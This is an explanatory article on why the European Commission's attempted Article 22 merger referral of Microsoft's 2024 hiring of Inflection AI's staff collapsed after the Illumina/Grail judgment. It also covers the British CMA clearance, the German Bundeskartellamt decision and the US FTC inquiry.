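# The European Commission's abandoned attempt to review Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI

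## The Microsoft and Inflection deal and the EU merger rules, March 2024

The European Commission, the EU's merger authority, never opened a review of Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection AI. It had invited member states to request one, and seven did, but they all withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot refer a merger to the Commission that it has no power to review itself (European Commission, 2024).

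Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on Microsoft's board, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) noted. The company, based in Palo Alto, California, built its own foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers use as the basis for products such as chatbots. Its product was Pi, a free chatbot launched in May 2023 and meant as a companion that would chat, advise and encourage. Inflection AI (2023) put its total funding at $1.525 billion after a round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft was therefore an investor well before the 2024 deal. Inflection was also building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to train its models.

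On 7 March 2024 Inflection AI released a new model. According to the company's own figures in *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the model reached more than 94% of the average performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation, and Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users. Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024) compared Pi's user numbers with OpenAI's 100 million weekly users the previous November.

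Twelve days later, on 19 March, most of the team left. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant. Nadella added that "several members" of the Inflection team were also joining, but did not mention a licence or a payment. The same day, Inflection AI presented the departures in *The new Inflection* (2024) as part of a change of business, in which the company would focus on custom AI models for commercial customers under a new chief executive, Sean White.

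### The terms of the deal

Britain's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, not just "several members". Its decision on the deal, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), is the fullest public account of the terms. The authority blacked out the exact number of hires, but press reports put Inflection's whole staff at about 70. The decision also cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, so the two companies were well on the way to an agreement when Inflection released its last model.

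The first of the deal's five parts was the job offers. Microsoft told the authority that no offer depended on other employees accepting theirs, that there was no minimum number of acceptances, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. The licence covered everything relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. Microsoft said its new employees needed to be able to use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned the technology and, because the licence was non-exclusive, could license it to others.

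In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the soliciting and hiring of the staff. The job offers and the other agreements were all conditional on this waiver, so it is hard to see the hires as unconnected career moves.

The last two parts kept the remaining company going. Microsoft raised the limit on the line of credit it already provided to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft assigned some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection needed the help because its new employees had to take over systems that their predecessors had built.

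Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The Competition and Markets Authority counted this access as part of the deal's overall effect, but its conclusions did not depend on it.

Inflection kept its intellectual property, Pi and Pi's users, and Hoffman stayed on its board. It planned to sell access to its newest model through Microsoft's Azure cloud and other platforms. Pi remained available, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on messages from free users to reduce the load on its computing resources. Microsoft told the British authority that buying the whole company had never been an option, since Microsoft already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

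A deal of this kind is called an acquihire, in which one company takes over another's team, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the firm. Usage varies, though, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* described the deal as resembling an "acqui-hire" without the acquisition, which implies an older sense in which the buyer does purchase the company. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the German competition authority focuses instead on the purpose of such deals, which is to move a firm's competitive potential to the buyer by hiring its specialists.

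### The reported price

The British authority blacked out every price in its published decision. The usual figure, about $650 million, comes from the press. The Information reported it first, citing a person involved in the transaction, and said most of it was a licensing fee. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, put the licence at $620 million and the waiver at around $30 million. Inflection declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Microsoft did not immediately respond.

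The breakdown fits the official description, in which the licence and the waiver are priced separately. But the Competition and Markets Authority also counted the line of credit in the "expected total consideration", and the reported $650 million leaves it out, so the redacted total may well be higher. According to Clifford Chance, German officials later valued the consideration at more than €400 million. That figure is compatible with the press reports but much less precise.

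Inflection used the fee to pay investors. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) cited one source as saying Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors would get back 1.5 times what they had put in. The fee could not have given every investor that return, since it was less than half of the $1.525 billion Inflection had raised. It was also a small fraction of the company's $4 billion valuation from the year before.

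### What counts as a merger in EU law

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation, determines whether the Commission may examine a deal like this. Companies must notify the Commission of a merger within the regulation's scope and may not complete it before clearance. If they break either rule, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their turnover. The Commission must prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition" in the EU or a substantial part of it, unless the companies offer changes that solve the problem. The first phase of a review lasts 25 working days and an in-depth investigation another 90, with possible extensions, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*. More than nine in ten cases end in the first phase.

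The legal term for a merger is a "concentration", which Article 3 defines as a lasting change of control over a business or part of one. This can happen when two independent businesses merge, or when one acquires control of all or part of another "by purchase of securities or assets, by contract or by any other means". Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, which can come from the right to use all or part of a firm's assets, among other sources.

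A bundle of contracts can be a concentration even without a purchase of shares. Dividing a deal into several agreements does not necessarily avoid the rules, because under recital 20 of the Council's regulation, transactions "linked by condition" should count as one concentration. The waiver linked Microsoft's job offers to its other agreements with Inflection in this way. The non-exclusive licence and the fact that employees resigned one by one still left room for argument, but the Commission considered the deal a concentration.

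### Why the deal fell below the thresholds

Companies must notify the Commission of a concentration only if their turnover meets the thresholds in Article 1. There are two alternative sets of thresholds, and a deal has to meet every condition in one of them.

| Turnover | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All the companies together, worldwide | more than €5 billion | more than €2.5 billion |
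| Each of at least two companies, in the EU | more than €250 million | more than €100 million |
| All the companies together, in each of at least three member states | no condition | more than €100 million |
| Each of at least two companies, in each of those three states | no condition | more than €25 million |

A merger that meets either set of thresholds still falls outside if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The 2004 regulation kept both sets from the EU merger law it replaced. *Merger Control 2026*, by Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, states that both are still in force and that there are no extra thresholds for particular sectors.

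Microsoft alone exceeded the thresholds in the first row many times over, with worldwide turnover of about $212 billion in 2023. The deal did not meet those in the second row, because both sets require at least two companies with substantial sales in the EU. Inflection would have needed EU sales of more than €100 million, and its main product was free.

Article 5 defines turnover as income from ordinary sales of products and services in the preceding financial year, after deducting rebates and taxes. Inflection's funding, users and valuation therefore did not count, and neither did the price Microsoft paid. When a buyer takes only part of a business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) noted in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that start-ups often have low turnover while representing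 "tremendous value".

A merger below the EU thresholds is in principle a matter for the member states. Most national systems also start from thresholds, and nobody had notified the Microsoft deal in any member state. Some authorities have a call-in power, which lets them demand notification of a merger that falls below the national thresholds. The Dutch authority had no such power and had long been asking for one.

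### How an Article 22 referral works

The remaining option was Article 22 of the Council's regulation, which allows member states to refer a merger to the Commission even if it falls below the EU thresholds. The Commission cannot take such a case on its own initiative, but under Article 22(5) it may tell one or more member states that it thinks a merger qualifies and invite them to refer it. The Commission chose this route for the Inflection deal.

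The deal must be a concentration within the meaning of Article 3, affect trade between member states, and threaten to "significantly affect competition" within the territory of the state or states making the request. Whether the merger would actually harm competition is a question for the review itself.

A state must make its request within 15 working days of the date of notification or, if no notification is required, of the date on which the merger was "made known" to that state. The term "made known" is vague, which mattered here. Microsoft announced the hiring in March 2024, but the Commission concluded only in July that the deal qualified, and the states made their requests after the Commission invited them to. If a public announcement were enough to start the 15-day period, the requests would have been months too late.

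Once the Commission receives a request, it must inform the companies and the other member states without delay. Those states then have 15 working days to join, and national deadlines for reviewing the merger are suspended in the meantime. After that period, the Commission has up to 10 working days to decide whether to take the case. If it doesn't decide in time, it is deemed to have accepted. For Inflection, the deadline was 19 September 2024.

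If the Commission had accepted the request, it would have taken over the case. The states that made the request could no longer have applied their own merger law to the deal, and the Commission could have asked the companies for a full notification. The ban on completing a merger before clearance applies only to steps the companies have not yet carried out when they learn of the request. It would have had little effect on Microsoft, since the Inflection team had been working there for months. The Commission would still have had its usual powers, including the power to order companies to undo a completed merger that it has found unlawful.

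Article 22 leaves open whether a member state that requests a review must be able to review the merger under its own law. The text covers "any concentration" below the EU thresholds and contains no such condition. Article 4(5) does contain one, since it lets companies ask for a transfer to the Commission only if at least three member states could review the merger under national law. This contrast favours a broad reading of Article 22. Recital 15 favours a narrow one, because it lets other states "which are also competent to review the concentration" join a request, and "also" suggests that the first state must be competent too. The Dutch authority had no power to review the Microsoft deal under Dutch law, so its request could be valid only under the broad reading.

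## How the Commission sought the case and lost it, 2021 to September 2024

The broad reading of Article 22 had been the Commission's policy since 2021. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, announced it in September 2020, according to MLex's *Dealmakers on notice as Illumina court loss bolsters EU regulator's stance*. On 31 March 2021, the Commission published guidance encouraging national authorities to refer certain mergers even if they fell below national notification thresholds. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court confirms European Commission's Article 22 EUMR referral policy* (2022), the Commission was likely to use the policy mainly against suspected killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a young rival to prevent future competition from it.

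Rules based on turnover tend to miss such purchases because the young company often has hardly any sales. The Commission could have proposed different thresholds, but the Council would have had to adopt them, whereas a new approach to Article 22 needed no legislation. The Commission insisted that it had always had the power to accept these referrals, although its opponents later argued in court that its practice had been to refuse them.

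### The test case: Illumina and Grail

Illumina, a US company that makes gene-sequencing systems, agreed on 20 September 2020 to take sole control of Grail, a US developer of blood tests for detecting cancer early. Illumina had founded Grail, spun it off in 2016 and still owned 14.5% of it. Stockwatch (2024) put the price at $7.1 billion. Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, so the companies did not have to notify the Commission or any national authority, according to the judgment that eventually decided the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024).

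The Commission received a complaint about the deal in December 2020. On 19 February 2021, several weeks before it published its guidance, it invited the member states to refer the deal. France requested a referral on 9 March. Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands joined, as did Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU but can join such requests under the agreement on the European Economic Area. The Commission accepted all six requests on 19 April, although the deal fell outside each country's merger rules.

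Illumina challenged the decisions in the General Court, the EU's lower court. It completed the purchase in August 2021 while the case was pending, with arrangements meant to keep it from controlling Grail in the meantime. On 13 July 2022 the General Court ruled for the Commission. The court held that a member state could refer any merger that met the conditions in Article 22, even if the state's own merger law didn't cover the deal or the state had no merger law.

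The General Court also ruled on when a merger counts as "made known" to a state, which starts the 15 working days the state has to make a request. It held that the period began with the Commission's invitation letter, not the companies' press release of September 2020. It found that the Commission had taken unreasonably long to send the letter, but did not consider this enough to show a breach of the companies' rights of defence.

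The Commission prohibited the merger on 6 September 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without clearance. Illumina and Grail had meanwhile appealed to the Court of Justice. The Commission asked for a fast-track procedure, since all its further decisions depended on its power to review the deal, but the Court's president refused because the case was too sensitive and complex. The appeal took two years, during which the Commission could rely on the General Court's ruling.

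On 21 March 2024, two days after Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's founders, Advocate General Emiliou sided with the companies in a non-binding opinion advising the Court on how to decide the case. According to Luther's *The ECJ judgement Illumina/Grail*, Emiliou's main concern was that companies would be unable to predict when and where they had to notify a merger. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*, he objected that the Commission would gain power over "almost any concentration, occurring anywhere in the world", regardless of turnover or price and even long after completion.

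### The invitation to refer the Inflection deal

Vestager at first thought the merger rules did not apply to the Inflection deal, telling reporters in April 2024 that "since it is not a merger it is not caught by merger rules" (Benzinga, *Is Microsoft's Talent Poaching Of Inflection Staff Inviting EU Antitrust Scrutiny?*). But she also suspected that the deal's form kept it out of the Commission's reach. According to PYMNTS, she said that if such hiring became a trend that circumvented the merger rules, this could be "eventually corrected".

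By June Vestager's position had changed. ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that the Commission was examining acquihires and that she wanted to make sure they did not escape merger control "if they basically lead to a concentration".

The Commission requested information from Microsoft and Inflection, and in July it concluded that the deal was a concentration and met all the criteria for an Article 22 referral. It later explained that the deal gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position in both generative foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced on the day of the hires that it would shift to its AI studio business. For these reasons, the Commission regarded the agreements as a structural change in the market.

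In this explanation, the deal's economic result matters more than its legal form. Microsoft had bought no shares, its licence was non-exclusive, and Inflection still ran Pi, so the Commission needed to show that Inflection's market position had moved to Microsoft. Inflection's own change of business was useful evidence of this. Pi's survival was an obvious counterargument, at least for chatbots, and the Commission did not address it in its short public statement.

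The Commission then sent the member states a letter inviting them to refer the deal, even though the appeal in Illumina/Grail was still pending and the Advocate General had advised against the Commission's policy. Seven states, which the Commission did not name, made requests, and it invited the other EU and European Economic Area countries to join them.

The Dutch authority, the ACM, made its own request public when it withdrew it. It had been concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant in AI chatbots, which could leave consumers and businesses with fewer options, weaken innovation and make it harder for others to enter the market. It pointed to the rapid growth in Pi's user base. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it "remains to be seen" whether Microsoft's stronger position would cause harm in the Netherlands, and that this was why an investigation was needed. The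 ACM also said Microsoft had obtained the intellectual property rights to Inflection's model and to Pi, which overstates what a non-exclusive licence gives.

The Commission did not publish the dates of the invitation letter or the requests, but they can be estimated from the time limits. The Commission had until 19 September to decide. If it had its full 10 working days, other states could join until about 5 September. If those states had their full 15 working days, the Commission told them of the first request in mid-August. It probably sent the invitation letter in late July or early August, assuming that the letter started the period for making a request, as the General Court had held. On this estimate, the Court of Justice ruled about two days before the period for joining ended.

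Microsoft might have argued that the requests were late, because the Commission's finding came four months after the company's announcement. The Commission had a good answer in the General Court's ruling on the invitation letter, but Illumina and Grail had appealed on this point too. The Court of Justice did not decide the point, because it ruled for the companies on their first ground.

### The judgment of 3 September 2024

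The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the six requests. It had to decide whether a state with its own merger law could refer a merger that its law did not allow it to review. Like the General Court, it considered the wording, history, context and purpose of Article 22.

ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024) reports that the Commission's lawyers mainly argued that the wording was clear, since it covers "any concentration" below the EU thresholds. Even the General Court had not thought the wording conclusive, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed. The wording was short and general, and the Court held that judges may look at a provision's background even if the provision appears clear.

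Article 22 dates from the first EU merger regulation of 1989. It became known as the "Dutch clause" because the Netherlands, which had no merger law at the time, wanted the Commission to be able to examine mergers that harmed competition on Dutch territory. The General Court had noted that the clause was never reserved for states without a merger law. The Court of Justice accepted this but found that it did not mean a state with a merger law could refer mergers it had no power to review itself. The drafting documents showed that the legislators knew some mergers would escape review whatever thresholds they chose, but none of the documents presented referrals as a way to catch them. By the time of the Inflection deal, the Netherlands had a merger law, so the clause no longer helped the Dutch authority.

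On context, the Court found most of the General Court's arguments inconclusive, but it thought that other parts of the regulation supported Illumina and Grail:

- After an Article 22 referral, only the states that made a request lose the right to apply their own competition law to the merger. The Commission takes their place, and the Court reasoned that it can only do so if they had the power to review the merger in the first place.
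- The merger must threaten competition within the territory of the requesting state. This suggested to the Court that the clause protects states that have no merger law or that prefer to leave a particular review to the Commission.
- Article 1 contains a simplified procedure for revising some of the EU thresholds. The legislators had therefore already provided a way to adapt the rules if the thresholds stopped catching harmful mergers.

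The first of these points also bears on the contrast between Article 22 and Article 4(5), which had seemed to favour the broad reading. The Court agreed that the two provisions differ in their conditions and aims, but it concluded that their different effects supported the narrow reading. A merger transferred under Article 4(5) counts as having an EU dimension, so no member state may apply its own competition law to it. Under Article 22, the Commission merely stands in for particular national authorities.

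The dispute over purpose centred on recital 11 of the regulation, which describes the referral rules as an effective "corrective mechanism". The General Court had read this as a way to correct gaps left by the turnover thresholds. The Court of Justice held that it concerned only the division of cases between the Commission and national authorities. The legislators had added the recital in 2004 because companies sometimes had to notify the same merger in several countries. The Court therefore recognised two aims for Article 22: to help states without a merger law, and to let the Commission handle a merger that would otherwise require several national reviews. The Court found support for this view in recital 15, which refers to other states that are "also competent". It thought this wording would make no sense unless the first state had to be competent too.

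The General Court had also relied on recitals about the effective control of "all concentrations". The Court of Justice replied that these words refer to mergers above the EU thresholds.

The Court then weighed the control of harmful mergers against the regulation's other aims, above all legal certainty. Companies must be able to tell easily whether they need to notify a merger, which authority to notify, and when to expect a decision. Turnover thresholds make this possible, but under the Commission's policy a merger that met no threshold anywhere could still face a review. The Commission had suggested that companies could informally tell every national authority about a merger. The Court considered this incompatible with an efficient system and found that companies would have trouble working out which procedure to follow.

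The ruling removed the basis for the prohibition and the €432 million fine, which Illumina (2024) announced it no longer had to pay. The company had already spun off Grail in June 2024, so the judgment did not reunite the two businesses.

### The enforcement gap

The best argument for the Commission was that some harmful mergers would now escape review altogether. Vestager made it on the day of the judgment, in a statement published with the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). She argued that a start-up with little turnover can be an important competitor because of its potential or its innovations, and that large companies may buy such firms to neutralise them. She cited the Commission's 2021 evaluation, which had found that some mergers below the EU thresholds could harm competition in Europe.

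The General Court had also reasoned that mergers below the EU thresholds fall to the member states by default, so under EU law a state can always ask the Commission to review one, even if it has chosen not to review small mergers itself. The court criticised the companies' position for creating uncertainty, since they wanted one rule for states with a merger law and another for states without.

The Court of Justice held that if the thresholds missed important mergers, only the EU legislators could remedy this, by revising the thresholds or creating a safeguard for such cases. The Commission could not extend its own powers by interpretation, because each EU institution must respect the powers of the others. The Court added that member states could lower their own thresholds. It also pointed to its 2023 Towercast judgment, under which national authorities can examine whether a merger that escaped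 prior review was an abuse of a dominant position.

The answer is convincing about who makes the law, but it offered little immediate help. New thresholds take time to adopt. The Towercast route requires a dominant company, and Vestager considered reviews after the fact slower, less certain and less effective. The distinction that the General Court criticised also remains, because Luxembourg, which had no merger law, could still refer a merger that the Netherlands could not.

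### The withdrawal

The ACM withdrew its request because it had no power to review the deal itself. It added that the other states had withdrawn theirs after consulting the Commission. On 18 September, one day before its deadline, the Commission announced that all seven states had withdrawn their requests and that it would take no decision. It also mentioned the withdrawal of requests to join, so more than seven states may have been involved.

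If any of the seven states had a call-in power, its request might have survived the judgment. In her statement on the judgment, Vestager said that several member states had introduced such powers in the last few years, and that the Commission would continue to accept referrals from states with jurisdiction under national rules. A state with a call-in power would still have had to meet the conditions of its national law, and the Court did not discuss whether a state must use the power before it refers a merger. Neither the Commission nor the Dutch authority said whether any of the seven had considered this.

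Other states might have been able to refer the deal without a call-in power. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, delivered on 30 September, Vestager (2024) named Luxembourg as an example of a state that could still make referrals, and noted that some states have thresholds based on deal size or market share. Germany was one candidate because its transaction value threshold makes a deal reviewable based on its price. But *Microsoft/Inflection* (Becker, Bien and Doganoglu, 2025) explains that the German authority later found that Pi had too few users in Germany to meet this test.

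Although it dropped the case, the Commission still called the agreements a concentration in its statement of 18 September. Vestager was a little more cautious in her speech, saying that agreements like those between Microsoft and Inflection "may constitute a structural change in the market" and be reviewable under the EU Merger Regulation. Microsoft disagreed. A spokesperson quoted in Foo's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* said that hiring talent promotes competition and "should not be treated as a merger". The Commission never took a formal decision on the deal, so Microsoft had nothing to challenge in court and the EU judges did not have to decide whether the deal was a concentration.

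## What the British and German authorities decided about the same deal, 2024

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had asked Microsoft for information by 22 March 2024, three days after the company announced the hires. It invited public comments in April and opened a formal inquiry on 16 July, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September, the day after the Court of Justice ruled in Illumina/Grail. Britain had left the EU, so the ruling did not affect the CMA's powers.

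The CMA found that the deal was a merger and that it did not threaten competition, two questions that the Commission never formally decided. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control and the deal also passes a test based on turnover or share of supply. It normally has four months to act on a completed merger, but here it had until 20 September, partly because the companies had failed to comply with formal demands for information.

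### Whether Microsoft acquired an enterprise

The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It need not be a company or have any minimum size, but a collection of "bare assets" is unlikely to count. The Supreme Court explained the difference in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. A firm that buys equipment and recruits staff on the open market is growing by its own efforts, which merger control is not meant to catch. A firm acquires an enterprise if it gets more from the assets together than it could have got by buying them separately, and if the extra benefit exists because another business had already used them in combination. The CMA also considers whether there is "economic continuity", meaning the old activity carries on under the new owner.

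The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Inflection's core team and its know-how were enough to make an enterprise, even without the licence. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a model or chatbot keeps its value only if capable people continue to develop it. Microsoft got an existing team from Inflection, with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. It would have had to build such a team if it had recruited engineers from many different firms.

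Microsoft argued that it had only recruited in a free labour market. The employees had resigned individually and accepted individual offers, whereas staff in a business sale transfer under an agreement between buyer and seller. The CMA replied that the legal route was not decisive, because the core of the team had still moved from one company to the other.

Microsoft also pointed out that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, so it could not know how many people would join. The CMA thought a company would naturally make such offers when competition for AI specialists was intense, and that Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually proved little. But all the offers depended on the waiver of claims against Microsoft, and the two companies had made commitments to keep the team together, whose details the CMA redacted.

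Microsoft argued that the non-exclusive licence protected its new employees from lawsuits. The CMA instead considered the combined effect of the deal, which gave Microsoft almost all of Inflection's staff, their knowledge and the right to use the technology, and left Inflection dependent on its former employees for support.

Microsoft's best argument was that Inflection's business had not continued at Microsoft. It described Inflection as an "AI studio" whose consumer and business products were inseparable, because Pi demonstrated the technology and sales to businesses would pay for it. Microsoft said that its new employees worked on Copilot, and that Inflection still controlled the "commercial destiny" of Pi and its other technology. Five days before the decision, Microsoft wrote to the CMA again, citing Inflection's latest announcement about Pi as further evidence.

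Under the Act, the CMA only had to show that part of Inflection's activities had moved to Microsoft. It focused on the development of consumer AI products, which had occupied most of Inflection's staff, and found that the team was continuing this work at Microsoft. Inflection's plans for business customers had been at an early stage. As evidence of continuity, the CMA cited papers for Microsoft's board, Suleyman's remarks to staff on the day of the announcement and planning documents from both companies. It redacted nearly all of their content, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the work on Copilot resembled the earlier work on Pi.

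### How the deal met the share of supply test

The deal failed the turnover test, which depends on the target's UK sales, so the CMA relied on the share of supply test. This test requires both enterprises to supply the same kind of goods or services in the UK and together account for at least 25% of that supply. The merger must also increase their combined share, by any amount. The CMA may choose how to define and measure the supply, and its definition does not have to match an economic market.

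The CMA used figures from the web analytics company SimilarWeb on UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. It published the figures as ranges.

| Chatbot | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| These three together | 60–70% | 60–70% |
| Google Gemini | 10–20% | 10–20% |
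| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Eight others, each | 0–5% | 0–5% |

The deal met this test only because ChatGPT was counted as Microsoft's. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10% of visits, so without ChatGPT the deal would not have met this test either. The Competition and Markets Authority considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft "material influence" over OpenAI's policy, which is enough to connect two enterprises under UK law. It was still investigating the partnership then and had not decided whether it could review the partnership as a merger. When it closed that investigation in March 2025, it said it did not believe Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025). This is consistent with how it treated OpenAI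 in the Inflection case.

Web visits are a rough measure of use because they leave out mobile apps and the versions of Copilot built into other Microsoft software. Microsoft had also chosen the 14 chatbots itself, on what it called an ad hoc basis, and said the list was incomplete. But the gaps would have to be very large to change the outcome. A share of 60% would fall below 25% only if the missing visits were at least 1.4 times the number counted.

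A more basic objection was that Microsoft had gained no share at all, because its new employees did not own a chatbot and Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available sign of the strength of the enterprise Microsoft had acquired. This is logical if the team was the enterprise, but the 0–5% share then measures what the team had achieved at Inflection, since no users moved to Microsoft.

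### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA did not find a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition, which is enough to justify an in-depth investigation at this stage of a British review. It examined consumer chatbots and foundation models, treating both as global markets, and asked whether the deal had removed a competitor that put real pressure on Microsoft or OpenAI.

Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Visits to Pi grew only slightly between January and April 2024, while those to many competitors rose substantially. Half of that period came at or after the time of the deal, so the trend is weaker evidence than the ranking. The CMA warned that little can be learned from market shares in an industry that changes so fast, so it also considered whether Pi could have become a serious competitor later. Its guidelines did not require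 it to show that Inflection's future products would probably have succeeded.

Pi's distinguishing feature was what Inflection called emotional intelligence, the ability to respond to users in a warm and supportive way. Inflection considered itself a leader in this, but there was no objective way to measure it. One competitor told the CMA that emotional intelligence was very important for chatbots, while another thought it would remain a marginal advantage at best outside uses such as online therapy. Several said that other chatbots had it too, and one named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.ai. Most could not assess Pi's because they did not know the product well or had no way to measure it. Companies usually study products that threaten them, so their lack of familiarity with Pi is fairly good evidence that it was not a threat.

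Microsoft's internal documents supported the same conclusion. They mentioned Inflection only occasionally, although Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans.

Inflection had barely begun to sell to businesses. Its website had a waiting list for a business version of its conversational technology, but Microsoft's documents showed no reaction to it. Potential customers could tell the CMA little because the product was so new. One had considered testing Inflection's model and ranked the company below other developers. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

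These findings can be consistent with the $650 million that Microsoft reportedly paid, because Inflection's team could be valuable to Microsoft, which had money and an established product, without being a strong competitor on its own. The CMA accepted that the team was talented, and two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers as its main strengths.

The evidence about what Inflection might have become is less complete. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents US states' top legal officers, argued in September 2026 that current market data can understate a start-up's importance if its people and research could support stronger competition later. The CMA had considered this possibility and found that Inflection had no strong advantage in innovation and would have struggled to win customers. But outside companies gave the CMA no evidence on whether Inflection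 could have become stronger. Microsoft, which had an interest in clearance, argued that subscriptions would not have paid for Inflection's models because Pi had so few users. Much of the other evidence on Inflection's prospects is blacked out.

### The German decision

After the Commission dropped the case in September, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether to review the deal. It examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders, and published its conclusion on 29 November in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). It found that the hiring and the terms for using Inflection's technology together amounted to a "de facto takeover", which is a merger under German law.

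The Bundeskartellamt could review the deal only under the transaction value threshold, which requires a price above €400 million and a target with substantial operations in Germany at the time of the acquisition. The price was high enough, but Pi had too few German users to meet the second condition, so the Bundeskartellamt closed the case without considering whether the deal harmed competition. It did not publish the number of users or say how many would have been enough.

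Pi's small number of users therefore prevented a review in Germany but not in Britain. In Britain, almost any number was enough, because ChatGPT had already taken Microsoft far above the 25% threshold. In Germany, the deal could be reviewed only if Inflection itself had substantial operations there. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, presented the case as proof that German law can cover acquihires. The legal form of an acquihire does not prevent a review, but a deal for a start-up with a free product and few German users can still escape one, whatever the price.

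### What the clearance implies for an EU review

The Commission would probably have cleared the deal as well. The CMA treated the markets as global, and much of its evidence, such as Microsoft's documents and competitors' views, would have been equally relevant to the Commission. The CMA also counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, which made the case against the deal as strong as possible. The EU standard of decisive influence is stricter than the British standard of material influence, so the Commission might have left ChatGPT out and found an even smaller overlap.

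The British decision did not bind the Commission, which might have had different evidence. The visits the CMA considered were from Britain, and the rapid growth in Pi's user base had worried the Dutch authority. The CMA also examined only the loss of Inflection as a direct competitor. The Commission could have investigated whether hiring the team had strengthened Microsoft in other ways, for example by keeping scarce specialists away from its competitors.

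Even though the CMA cleared the deal, the Dutch authority may have been right to want an investigation. It had said only that harm was possible, and the CMA ruled that out after reading internal documents and questioning competitors and customers.

The British and German findings support the Commission's view that the deal was a concentration, but they don't establish that it was one under EU law, because each authority applied its own national definition of a merger. Neither finding led to a prohibition or a fine, so Microsoft had little reason to challenge them in court.

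### The US inquiry

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating the deal, to find out whether Microsoft had structured it to avoid scrutiny. The FTC wanted information about how the companies had negotiated it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Microsoft’s Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says* (2024).

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the US authorities in advance. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, by the US think tank American Action Forum, says the duty applies only if the buyer acquires voting securities or assets, so hiring a team and taking a non-exclusive licence may not trigger it. The authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report. If the FTC found that Microsoft should have reported this one, it could seek a fine or suspend the transaction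 during a full investigation, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. Microsoft said it was "confident" that it had met its legal obligations, in a statement quoted by Quartz's *Microsoft's weird Inflection AI deal is now in the antitrust spotlight*.

The FTC has not announced any result. In January 2026, The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) listed Microsoft's deal among several similar ones and noted that regulators had not unwound any of them. The National Association of Attorneys General's article begins with the Inflection deal but mentions no FTC charge or settlement. The inquiry may have ended without an announcement or may still be open.

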